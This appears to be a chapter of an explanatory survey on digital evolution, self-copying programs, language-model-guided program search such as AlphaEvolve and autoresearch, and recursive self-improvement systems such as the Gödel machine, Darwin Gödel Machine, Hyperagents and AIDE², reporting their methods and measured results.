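Self-copying programs took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs. In another 1,000 runs, only three had a takeover within 128 epochs, so few populations can have contained a successful self-copier from the start. Takeovers were about as common without random mutation. In a version of Forth, another language, almost every run had a takeover within 1,000 epochs, helped by a single-byte command that could copy itself. No takeovers occurred in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction. The shortest self-copier the experimenters could write was 60 bytes long in SUBLEQ and 25 bytes long in a modified version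 of the language.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copiers arose mainly because programs modified themselves and one another, and much less by chance. Two of them helped revise that conclusion two years later. The 2024 experiments could detect self-copiers only after they had spread. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) tested for self-copying directly by running a program repeatedly beside random partners and checking whether this produced working copies. They then counted how many programs each method had to test, on average, to find one self-copier.

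| Source of the programs | Programs tested per self-copier |
|---|---|
| Interacting programs | 5 million |
| Completely random bytes | 29 million |
| Random bytes, about half of them commands | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 also made common | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can set the two pointers exactly one program length apart. Interaction was about six times better than completely random bytes at finding self-copiers, but a simple adjustment to the random generator was about ten times better than interaction. People made that adjustment knowing how the language worked, so its success was not due to chance alone. Still, interaction is clearly not an especially powerful way to discover self-copiers. They do need it to spread, since a program that never interacts with another has nowhere to put its copy.

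These self-copiers also depend heavily on the simulated computer, which carries out each copy command for them. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) contrasts them with von Neumann's machine, which had to contain its own constructor.

### Why novelty runs out

Most artificial evolutionary systems produce a burst of adaptation and then stagnate, according to *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026). In Tierra's longest runs, programs with around 80 instructions dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Programs of 400 to 800 instructions then replaced them within one or two million executed instructions. Ray saw more upheavals after that, but no lasting move to a very different range of lengths.

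One reason is that these worlds contain so little. Tierra had only memory, processor time and other programs, so once a program copied itself efficiently and resisted the common parasites, few changes could help it much. Avida rewarded nine functions. The lineage that Lenski and colleagues followed was performing all nine by its 306th step, after which no new function could be rewarded.

Copying errors also limit how long a program can become. If each instruction has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being miscopied, near the top of Ray's usual range, a program of L instructions produces a perfect copy with probability

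(1 − 1/1,000)ᴸ

The chance of copying a program without error is 92% for the 80-instruction ancestor but only 25% for a program of 1,400 instructions. Two of Ray's populations died out soon after their most common programs grew to between 700 and 1,400 instructions. He suspected that errors had accumulated faster than selection could remove them.

Researchers call a system open-ended if it avoids such a plateau. A common definition, given in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025), is the ongoing production of new, adaptive structures with no built-in limit on their diversity or complexity. The paper notes that there is no full consensus on the definition. A finite experiment can't show that this production will continue forever, and it is hard to say what should count as new.

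*Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) describes a scheme by Wolfgang Banzhaf and colleagues that distinguishes three levels of novelty. Variation fits an existing model of the system, as a Tierra program of a new length would. Innovation requires a change to the model, as the first parasite arguably did. Transformation requires a change to the concepts people use to build such models. Banzhaf and colleagues call a system open-ended if it keeps producing innovation and transformation. *TerraLingua* (2026) points out that most definitions of open-endedness require researchers to choose in advance what to measure, although an open-ended system may produce novelty that nobody thought to measure. Researchers who build AI agents often rely more on human judgment. For example, *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) describes open-endedness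 as continually generating things that people find new, interesting and learnable.

In *Hash Chemistry*, Horiguchi and Sayama (2026) tried to remove the ceiling by letting patterns on a grid grow to any size. When two patterns compete, the one with the higher score copies itself over the other, with occasional errors. A hash function, which is a formula that assigns an effectively arbitrary number to any pattern, sets the score, so there might always be a larger pattern that scores higher.

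On grids up to 300 cells wide, new patterns kept appearing for 20,000 steps, but their average size stayed at two or three cells. On grids 320 to 400 cells wide, in half or more of the runs, a single structure grew to tens of thousands of cells and took over. The software chose competitors by picking two occupied cells at random, so a pattern with 10% of the cells had a

1 − 0.9² = 19%

chance of entering the next contest, compared with about 2% for a pattern with 1%. Large patterns got more chances to copy themselves just by being large. The small grids had novelty without growth, and the large ones had growth that owed little to better scores.

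### Would a richer world select for intelligence?

Self-copying gives a population variation and selection, but selection favors programs that get copied, and any code that doesn't help with copying takes up space and time. Intelligence therefore evolves only if it produces enough extra copies to make up for the space and time it uses. Ray, citing the theorist Peter Cariani, also acknowledged that devices developing their own criteria for success may not be useful to people, because those criteria could differ from ours.

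The usual reply is that the programs' worlds have been too simple. Animals had to find food, avoid predators and deal with one another, and intelligence helped some of them leave more offspring. Programs in a world with harder problems might face similar pressure. Barricelli tested a version of this idea in 1959 and 1960 by having groups of numbers play a small board game to decide which would get contested squares. In several runs, more of the groups came to play with some skill, but the results were inconsistent, and in at least one run a parasite interfered with further improvement.

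Competing programs can give each other harder problems to solve. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used language models to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs share a simulated memory and try to make each other crash. Each new program competed against all the earlier ones. Later programs were more robust against opponents in general, but separate runs converged on similar behaviour. Competition can therefore keep improving programs without making their abilities more and more varied.

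Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) tested the reply most directly in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*. They began with 524,288 random 32-byte programs in the machine code of the Z80, a real processor. They placed the programs on 32 separate grids, each with its own formula to calculate, such as n² + n. When two programs were paired, one that gave the right answer for three test inputs had at least a 70% chance of running with its partner, compared with 30% for one that failed. Programs that passed still had to copy themselves when they ran.

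Self-copying and correct calculation both evolved, but at first they interfered with each other. The earliest successful self-copiers filled all 32 bytes with copying instructions, and the number of formulas solved fell as they spread. Later self-copiers used a more powerful instruction and needed as few as four bytes for copying. This left room for calculation, and the number of formulas solved rose again. The compact self-copiers survived mutation better, so they also took over in worlds without formulas, though more slowly.

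Programs that met only others on their own grid solved nothing beyond straight-line formulas such as 2n. When 5% of pairings drew a partner from the whole population, solutions to easy formulas could spread and become starting points for harder ones, including some with n² and n³. Devoting all 524,288 programs to one formula at a time worked much worse, solving at most 15 of the 32 formulas even with partial credit for nearly correct answers.

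So a richer environment can make self-copying programs evolve abilities other than copying, though the abilities were modest and people had chosen the formulas. Cicala and colleagues also ran a version in which the software copied the programs, as in an ordinary evolutionary search. It solved more of the hard formulas, because programs could use all 32 bytes for calculation and were always copied exactly. Making programs copy themselves therefore seems to be a handicap when people can already specify the problem. The self-copying populations did reach their solutions by more varied routes, which might be valuable in a search with no known target, but the experiment tested only polynomials.

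## What changes when a language model proposes the changes?

AutoML-Zero and Avida changed code at random, so most of their changes were useless or harmful. A large language model has learned from a great deal of human-written code, so the edits it proposes usually run and often make sense. The rest of the method is ordinary evolutionary search. An evaluator scores each new program, and the software puts the best ones into the model's next prompt (the text it responds to) as examples to improve on.

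### Why more of the changes are useful

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, give the example of a program that trains an image classifier. One line chooses the method for adjusting the network's weights:

```python
return optax.adam(learning_rate)
```

The language model replaces it with a well-known variant, which also shrinks the weights slightly at each step:

```python
return optax.adamw(learning_rate, weight_decay=1e-4)
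```

Suppose that a random search has to pick one of 200 functions, one of 50 optional settings and one of 20 values. It has

200 × 50 × 20 = 200,000

combinations to choose from, and only one is this edit. A language model has seen many programs that use this function with this setting. If it picks the function one time in five, the setting one time in two and the value one time in five, it proposes the edit once in 50 tries. These numbers are invented, but they show how several modest preferences multiply into a large advantage.

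The advantage is even greater when a program needs two changes at once. By Campaigne's arithmetic, two independent changes, each with a one-in-200,000 chance, take 40 billion trials on average, while two with a one-in-50 chance take 2,500. A language model can often need even fewer trials, because the changes it proposes aren't independent. Suppose one edit makes a program read the weight decay from a list of settings, and another adds it to the list. The first edit alone crashes the program, and the second alone does nothing. Minsky's instructions that had to use the same box posed the same difficulty. Programmers normally make both edits together, so a model that has learned from their code tends to do so too.

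The model can also use more than a score. The only feedback Friedberg's machine received was whether one bit was right, whereas a prompt can include error messages, equations and research papers.

### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

In *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), Joel Lehman and colleagues evolved programs that designed walking robots in a simulator, using a model trained on code to make the mutations. FunSearch followed in 2023. Its developer, Google DeepMind (2025), says this was the first time functions written by a language model had helped discover new, provably correct knowledge on an open scientific problem. AlphaEvolve extended the method in 2025.

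| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it can change | One Python function, up to 10 or 20 lines | Whole files in any language, up to hundreds of lines |
| Candidates it needs | Millions | Thousands |
| Time to test a candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many chips at once |
| Effect of a better language model | None | Better results |

A search that needs fewer candidates can test each one for longer. A million 20-minute tests take about 330,000 hours of computing, enough to test 3,300 candidates for 100 hours each.

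AlphaEvolve works as follows:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes the evaluator.
2. The software picks a program from its database to improve, along with a few others as inspiration.
3. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt.
4. A language model writes edits, each consisting of a passage to find and its replacement.
5. The evaluator tests the edited program, starting with easy tests so that bad programs fail early.
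6. The software adds promising programs and their scores to the database.

The 2025 version used two Gemini models, a fast one that produced many ideas and a stronger one that produced fewer but better ones. The database keeps separate populations and different kinds of programs so one early success doesn't take over the search.

To test whether the evolution mattered, Novikov and colleagues gave the model the same starting program every time instead of its best results so far. The model did clearly worse on two mathematical tasks. On the matrix task described below, results were also worse when they used only a small language model or allowed only one function to change. They averaged only three runs of each version, but both the language model and the search around it seem to have contributed.

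### Multiplying matrices with fewer steps

A matrix is a table of numbers, and training a neural network consists largely of multiplying matrices. The standard method takes eight multiplications to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices. Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication* (2022) explains that in 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven, though it needs more additions. His method also works on larger matrices, because each entry can itself be a matrix. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so using Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, compared with 64 by the standard method.

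AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 multiplications and works for complex numbers, which include the ordinary ones. People already knew methods with fewer than 49 multiplications, but those either couldn't be nested in this way or worked only in a special arithmetic with just two numbers. Nesting the new method five times multiplies 1,024 × 1,024 matrices with 48⁵ multiplications instead of 49⁵, about 10% fewer. That count leaves out additions and the time spent moving data.

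AlphaEvolve evolved a program to search for the 48 steps, rather than guessing them directly. It started from a standard method that gradually adjusts numbers to reduce an error. Over 15 mutations, AlphaEvolve changed how the starting numbers were chosen, added random noise and introduced a penalty that pushed the numbers towards whole and half numbers. The evaluator rounded the results and checked that they gave exact answers. It also recorded how often a search succeeded from different random starts, so a more reliable program could score higher before it broke any record. AlphaEvolve reduced the best known number of steps for 14 matrix sizes.

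Novikov and colleagues also tried it on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. For example, it arranged 593 spheres in 11 dimensions so that they all touched a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. The previous record was 592. Outside mathematicians suggested most of the problems and advised on how to present them to the system.

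### Savings at Google

A data centre wastes capacity when a job uses up a machine's processors but leaves much of its memory free, since no other job can then use the memory. AlphaEvolve found a formula for choosing a machine:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c and m are the shares of the machine's free processor capacity and free memory that the job would use. A job that would use half of each gives a score of −3, while one that would use 90% of the processor capacity and 10% of the memory gives about −10.1. The formula therefore gives higher scores to machines on which the job would use similar shares of both. Google tested it on workloads not used in the search, then introduced it across its data centres, where it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. Google preferred it to a neural network partly because engineers can read and debug it.

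AlphaEvolve also improved the training of Gemini, the model that powers it. Chips multiply large matrices in smaller tiles, and it found a better rule for choosing the tile sizes. The code that does the multiplying ran 23% faster on average, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%. Running 23% faster shortens this code's own running time by

1 − 1/1.23 ≈ 19%

so it probably accounted for only about 5% of the training time, and even an instant version would have saved no more than that. This is recursive self-improvement in the broad sense, but the direct gain was small. The saving in labour may matter more, since the work took days instead of several months of engineers' time.

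Researchers have since used AlphaEvolve more widely. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how they used it to help prove that some problems, including a version of the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities), are hard to solve even approximately. Others have built open versions, including *CodeEvolve* (2025), which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine tests, so the method doesn't depend on Google's private software.

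### Agents that tune small training runs

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy released a much simpler system called autoresearch. Schmid's *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* describes its rules. An agent edits one file of training code, trains a small language model for exactly five minutes and tests how well the model predicts text. The agent can't edit the test, and it keeps a change only if the result improves.

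Karpathy let an agent work on code he had already tuned by hand. Fortune (2026) reports that it ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. With so many attempts, some changes will seem to help by luck, but the 20 changes also worked together on a larger model, which is better evidence. They cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11%, according to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026). Apidog reports that a further round cut it to 1.65 hours, a total reduction of 18%.

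The method also works on ordinary software. Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, used a variant to speed up a program that reads web templates. Willison reports that about 120 experiments led to 93 recorded changes, one of which cut the time it takes to read a template by about 12%.

These numbers don't show how much a random search over the same settings would have found, a comparison Li and Talwalkar recommended for architecture search. Public contests allow a comparison with people instead. METR (2026) examined the NanoGPT speedrun, in which contestants train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, they cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes over 77 records. Four of those records were credited to an AI agent and a person together. METR's researcher judged all four to be shallow or moderate improvements, but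 found them similar to recent human ones. One agent discovered that the software had been ignoring a setting for months without anyone noticing.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a larger attempt in May, on a version of the contest that allows changes only to the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the weights) and related settings. Two coding agents, using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, made about 10,000 runs. Their best result took 2,930 training steps, while the human record was 2,990. The agents had seen the human entries and borrowed heavily from them, and people intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress.

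### Optimizers "from zero"

In *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026) used language models to evolve another kind of optimizer, which searches for the input that gives the best result when it can only try inputs and observe what happens, as an engineer might adjust a machine without knowing how it works. In a learned optimizer, a neural network controls how the search proceeds, based on what has happened so far.

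One agent edited the optimizer's code, and another edited the instructions that both agents followed. After each edit, the system trained the new neural network briefly and tested it. The search took 100 steps from a deliberately simple starting point. Yu and colleagues report that the resulting optimizers beat the best human-made ones on single-goal, constrained and multi-goal problems.

They describe the first of these results as a "performance leap" of 121.7%. They score single-goal problems from 0, for no progress, to 1, for the best possible answer. A score can more than double only if it starts below 0.5, so the figure may instead mean that the new score was 121.7% of the old one, a gain of about a fifth.

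"From zero" also means something different here than in AutoML-Zero, which started with empty programs and simple arithmetic. Yu and colleagues started with a complete working project, and their language model already knew about existing optimizers. Their result is good evidence that agents can redesign a learning system, but not that they can invent one from nothing.

### The algorithms of October and November 2026

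In October 2026, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model. *New Math from OpenAI*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and that each solution took about three hours of computing on average. The model did much of the checking itself while it worked, whereas AlphaEvolve runs a long search with a separate evaluator. About 42% of the main results also came with proofs that a computer can check, according to therandomarchivist's *The Day Proofs Became Cheap*.

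One result was a faster way to multiply whole numbers. The school method takes about n² steps for numbers with n digits, so doubling the length quadruples the work. In 2019, Harvey and van der Hoeven reduced this to about n log n steps in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*, so doubling the length slightly more than doubles the work. OpenAI's model found a method that needs slightly fewer steps than theirs, which very few people had expected.

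The model also found a faster Fourier transform, which splits a signal such as a sound recording into its frequencies. The usual method takes about n log n steps for n samples. In October, the model found a method that takes slightly fewer, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse*. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* describes a much larger improvement in November. For very large n, the new method comes as close as one likes to n√(log n) steps, and OpenAI also proved that no method of the same general kind can do fundamentally better.

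These formulas leave out constant factors, which can decide whether a method is useful. For about a million samples, log₂ n is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5. If each step took the same time in both methods, the new one could be at most about 20 ÷ 4.5 ≈ 4.5 times faster. If its steps took five times as long, it would be slower. Even for a billion samples, the maximum speedup is only about 5.5 times.

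Integer multiplication has the same difficulty in a more extreme form. According to Henry (2025), the 2019 method applies only to numbers larger than 2 to the power 1729¹², which have about 7 × 10³⁸ binary digits. *Integer Multiplication in NlogN Time* (2019) notes that a major software library uses an older method with a slightly worse formula. OpenAI's new method isn't practical either.

For matrix multiplication, the model lowered the exponent, the power of n that describes how the work grows for n × n matrices, from about 2.371 to 2.25. In November it proved that no exact method can have a lower exponent, so future machines can't improve on it. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) notes that the proof doesn't make any computation faster. AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method has a higher exponent, about 2.79, when applied recursively. The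 speedup in Gemini's training came from better tile sizes, which left the mathematics of the multiplication unchanged, and not from that method.

### The need for cheap, trustworthy tests

Karpathy's 700 experiments were possible because each took five minutes. If each had required a two-month training run, running them one after another would have taken more than a century. Researchers therefore test ideas on small models and hope that the improvements carry over to larger ones. Karpathy's improvements did carry over to a larger model, but that model was still fairly small.

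The test also determines what counts as an improvement. The New Guard, a blog, describes 127 experiments with autoresearch on a laptop. Every sophisticated technique made the results worse, and only changes that made the model faster helped. Five minutes of training on a slow computer favours speed, and a longer run might have favoured different changes. An agent that follows such a test perfectly could still choose the wrong design for a large model.

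Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaEvolve can't handle tasks that need experiments done by hand. Chen and colleagues likewise found in their survey that self-improvement was strongest where a formal proof checker or another reliable test was available, and weakest where a model judged its own work. Writing a good test can also take a long time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

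A test can also miss a discovery that nobody asked for, because a proof checker can confirm that a proof is correct but not that it is important. OpenAI's paper on the matrix exponent also contained a proof that the number of logic gates needed to check a list for duplicates grows faster than the length of the list. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) reports that experts had sought a result of this kind for decades, but that it was outside researchers who noticed it. One of them, Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University, thinks it may be more important than the main result.

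### Does the model only recombine human ideas?

Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes* describes a common view that AI is good at combining ideas already in the literature but not at coming up with truly new ones. The experiments on training code mostly fit this view. In one Prime Intellect run that accepted only ideas that passed a novelty check, neither agent improved on the starting point. The edits that led AlphaEvolve to its matrix method also used familiar techniques, such as adding noise.

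But people also make most of their progress by recombining ideas. METR classified the NanoGPT records by where their ideas came from. Ideas imported from elsewhere made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas another 3.0 times, and newly invented ones another 1.6 times. These factors multiply to roughly the total speed-up of 31, with imported and adapted ideas together accounting for about a twentyfold gain. An AI that could only recombine known ideas might therefore still speed up research considerably.

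Recombining known techniques can also produce something new. Every technique in the program that found the 48-multiplication method was known, but nobody had found a method of this kind in 56 years. The mathematical results of late 2026 are stronger evidence against the view that AI can't go beyond human ideas. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that OpenAI's models disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed claim about how hard some problems are that hundreds of papers relied on. The models could not have reached that result by repeating what experts believed. Ryan Williams of MIT said the kind of problem behind the duplicate-checking proof had essentially been a "black hole" for research since the early 1970s.

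The proofs presumably still use many human techniques, and OpenAI has asked groups of experts to identify and credit the ideas behind the computer science and physics results. But nearly all human proofs build on earlier work too, so calling a proof recombination for that reason is weak evidence of what AI can't discover. The evidence for a real limit is stronger in AI training, where new ideas are harder to test than proofs, but it is also older. Prime Intellect's agents found no new ideas in two weeks, but they used models that were publicly available in May, so the result doesn't show that later models would fail too.

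## Can a system improve the part of itself that does the improving?

A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions a processor can run, and an optimizing compiler also tries to make those instructions faster. Because a compiler is itself a program, it can compile itself. Suppose someone first builds an optimizing compiler with a crude translator, and the result takes 60 seconds to compile a large project. The compiler then compiles its own source code, and the new copy does the same job in 40 seconds. Repeating the step brings no further speedup, because the slow and fast copies come from the same source code and so apply the same optimizations. Both turn any given program into the same output, so when the fast copy compiles the compiler's source, it produces an exact copy of itself.

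The compiler became faster but no better at inventing optimizations, all of which came from the people who wrote its source. AlphaEvolve's 1% saving in Gemini's training time was the same kind of gain. For a system to keep improving itself, each version has to make better improvements than the last. A higher score on ordinary tasks doesn't establish that, because a version that solves more problems may be no better at producing its successor. To find out, an experimenter would give two successive versions the same program to improve and the same budget, then test the improved programs on problems that neither version had seen.

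### Heuristics that rewrite heuristics

Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher, tried to build such a system in the late 1970s and early 1980s. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two of his programs. The Automated Mathematician used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to propose, extend and judge mathematical concepts. Its successor, EURISKO, stored the heuristics themselves as objects that it could modify and test. A rule such as "if something rarely works, make it more specific" could then apply to a mathematical idea, another rule or itself.

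In principle, a better rule for improving rules would speed up all later improvements. But Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on self-improving programs since the 1980s, pointed out in 1987 that EURISKO needed a person to interpret its output and remove unproductive heuristics by hand. It couldn't reliably work out for itself which heuristics had helped, so it couldn't keep improving without that person.

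This is Minsky's credit assignment problem at a higher level, where it takes more work to solve. Suppose judging a heuristic takes 100 problems. A heuristic for making heuristics is only as good as the heuristics it makes, so judging it on 100 of them takes 10,000 problems. Everyone who has tried to measure an improver since then has faced the same multiplication.

### Proving a change before making it

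Schmidhuber's own proposal, the Gödel machine of 2003, replaces the human judge with mathematical proof. *The New AI* explains that the machine works on its problems with whatever software it starts with while also running a proof searcher. The searcher can write a replacement program into a reserved area of memory, and this program may change any part of the machine's software. The machine runs the program only after finding a proof that doing so will raise its expected utility, typically the total reward expected over its remaining lifetime.

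The machine needs a description of itself to prove anything about its own future. Its axioms specify what each hardware instruction does and what resources it uses, what is known about the environment, how to calculate utility, and what software the machine started with, including the axioms themselves. This self-reference doesn't lead to an infinite regress, for much the same reason that the self-printing Python program avoided one.

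If U is expected utility, the machine has to prove that

U(switch to the new program now) > U(keep the current software and go on searching)

The right-hand side includes the chance of finding an even better program later, so a small gain that would block a larger one doesn't qualify. Schmidhuber's *2006* (2007) adds that every rewrite can be optimal by the machine's own measure of utility, even one that destroys the proof searcher. A Gödel machine could therefore replace the part of itself that does the improving, with a guarantee that the change was worthwhile.

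But the guarantee applies only to changes that a Gödel machine can prove beneficial. It may never find such a proof, in which case it keeps its original software even if useful changes exist. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that these proofs are impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions. Even a tool that runs tests, for example, can confuse a coding agent if the tool was designed for a different setup. Proving that a change is beneficial would require predicting how a neural network with billions of weights will respond to tasks it hasn't yet been given.

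### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and their colleagues replaced proof with testing. The Darwin Gödel Machine, or DGM, starts with one coding agent, which consists of a fixed language model and a scaffold. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing whole files. The DGM then repeats these steps:

1. The software chooses a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
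2. A language model reads records of the parent's attempts at coding tasks and proposes a general improvement.
3. The parent edits its own code to make that improvement, which produces a child.
4. The software tests the child on ten tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. If the child still runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. The software discards the rest.

The choice of parent favours agents that score well and have few children. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), an analysis of the DGM's records, gives the formula. An agent's chance of selection is proportional to

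σ(10(s − 0.5)) ÷ (1 + c)

where s is the share of tasks it solves, c is its number of children, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). An agent that solves half its tasks and has four children gets 0.5 ÷ 5 = 0.10. One that solves 30% and has no children gets about 0.12, so the weaker agent is slightly more likely to have the next child.

After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, which consists of real faults in Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages. The agents had learned to view files a few lines at a time, replace short passages instead of whole files, and make several attempts before picking the best. These changes also worked with another language model. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the older Claude used in the search, the original scaffold solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved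 59.5%.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the DGM without its archive, so that each round had to edit the latest working agent. Progress suffered because one bad change made later improvements harder. In the full run on SWE-bench, two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their parents, much as EQU in Avida evolved through a harmful mutation.

In another version, the original agent edited every descendant, so the editor never improved. Scores rose at first, but the gains soon tapered off. The two versions differed only in which agent did the editing, and the full DGM did better on both benchmarks, which suggests that its later agents were better editors than the original. The evidence is limited, though, because the released records contain only one run of each version on each benchmark, and a lucky discovery early in a run can help every agent that inherits it.

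The DGM couldn't change how it chose parents or diagnosed their failures. It also depended on its task being programming rather than something like writing poetry, because an agent that gets better at editing code should also get better at editing its own.

### A direct measurement of improving

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extended the DGM so that the diagnosis could change too. Each hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both. They tried hyperagents on tasks where coding skill isn't enough, such as predicting whether a conference will accept a research paper. The original DGM typically scored zero there unless people customised it. Hyperagents started at zero and reached a median accuracy of 71%.

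That is only better performance, but they also measured improving separately. They froze a meta agent, let it produce up to 50 new task agents, and calculated

imp@50 = score of the best new agent − score of the starting agent

The best agent is the one with the highest score on a separate validation set, so the final test doesn't influence the choice. The researchers took hyperagents that had evolved on paper reviewing and on designing rewards for a simulated robot, and gave them the unfamiliar job of grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The table gives the median results.

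| Meta agent | Starting task agent | imp@50 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.00 |
| Original | Evolved | 0.10 |
| Evolved | Original | 0.62 |
| Evolved | Evolved | 0.63 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the evolved meta agent, which had begun keeping records of which changes raised scores and notes on what to try next. For example, it noted that one earlier version was accurate but rejected too many papers, that another was better balanced, and that the next version should combine them. These practices help improve almost anything, which explains why they transferred to grading mathematics. This is the clearest example so far of a system improving its own ability to improve.

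The size of the effect is harder to interpret. The original task agent scored zero partly because it didn't put its answers in the required format, so some of the 0.63 reflects learning how to submit an answer. The original meta agent was also deliberately simple and very poor at making improvements, so it was easy to beat.

The advantage shrank over a longer run. When the meta agents could keep changing for 200 rounds, those starting from evolved hyperagents reached 0.64 and those starting from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that could easily be chance. Experience with other tasks gave them a head start, but there was no good evidence that it raised their final level or that progress was accelerating. Zhang and colleagues likewise conclude that they haven't shown self-accelerating improvement.

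*FreeEvolve* (2026) reports another gain in a system's ability to improve. Its agents decide for themselves how to run an improvement campaign, and another process learns from the outcomes how to run later ones. The system matched or beat hand-designed methods in four environments and got better with experience. It carried over a way of organising the work rather than knowledge of a particular subject.

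### AIDE² and the ignition test

The company Weco AI ran a similar comparison on agents that do AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's system, AIDE². An inner agent works on tasks such as training a model or improving a scheduling algorithm, while an outer agent rewrites the inner agent's code. Every new version gets the same amount of money to spend on each task, so it can raise its score only by using that money better. The system keeps a version only if its solutions do better on data that the inner agent never sees.

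In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven. The inner agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for a research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. On four other benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, the final agent matched or beat the engineers' agent.

The original inner agent always worked on its best solution so far. The final version pursued several approaches at once and regularly tried a different approach on the leading solution. It also replaced its full history with short summaries, which made its prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks. One evolved rule was supposed to stop the agent from choosing solutions that had scored well by luck, but it never changed a choice when Srikanth and colleagues replayed it over the later tests.

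In this run, Weco's human-designed agent ran the outer loop and did all the rewriting. The seven improvements therefore show that the evolving agent got better at research tasks, but they don't show whether it could improve agents better than Weco's agent could.

Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call an "ignition test" to try to settle this. They put the best agent from the first 50 steps in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the human-designed agent. Each got three runs of 50 steps, starting from the same inner agent. The evolved agent finished with an average score of 0.780 and the human-designed one with 0.782. The evolved agent got close to its final score after about 20 steps, while the other took about 40, but three runs each were too few to establish a difference.

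A tie is still a good result for an agent that took days to evolve, but swapping in an equal improver wouldn't make the next round faster. A more decisive test would take a long time because comparing two improvers means running a whole campaign with each of them several times. The same problem made EURISKO's heuristics hard to judge. The six short runs weren't enough to settle the question, and at the pace of the original eight-day run, they would take about 24 days if done one after another.

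### Better ways to choose the next change

People have also redesigned the improvement procedure themselves. A DGM-style agent normally edits itself after looking at one failed task. In August, *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a system in which agents get more evidence. Sometimes an agent sees its attempts at two different tasks, which may reveal a shared weakness. At other times, it sees how another agent handled the same task and adapts what that agent did well.

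Liu and colleagues explain the advantage with a simple model. A failure makes every feature of the scaffold that the task needed a suspect, and

chance of a repair = s × (faulty suspects ÷ all suspects)

where s is the chance of fixing a fault once the editor has picked the right feature. Suppose that a task needs ten features and one of them is faulty. An editor choosing at random picks it one time in ten. If a second task fails because of the same fault, and the two tasks have only three features in common, the chance rises to one in three. The comparison misleads the editor if the two failures have different causes, since the real fault may then lie outside the overlap.

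They compared the Mendel machine with the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), an earlier successor to the DGM that chooses parents by how well their descendants do. Both started from an agent that solved 50.8% of 60 Polyglot tasks, and both had 200 test runs and 24 edits. HGM reached 77.9% and the Mendel machine reached 93.2%. The Mendel machine reached 79.7% without the comparisons across tasks and 74.6% without those between agents. High costs limited the number of repeated runs, but the gap on Polyglot is large.

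The Mendel machine is probably a better improver than HGM, but people designed the difference between them. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether the machine's later agents edited themselves better than its earlier ones, so its high scores are evidence only of better performance.

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, November 2026) describes ELITE, a system that tries to improve a coding agent without using task scores. ELITE proposes seven changes to the current agent and implements each one separately. It checks that the resulting programs run, and a language model then reads their code and combines the changes that seem to work well together. In one case, the model combined a change that let the agent read a command's full output with one that showed it whether the command had succeeded.

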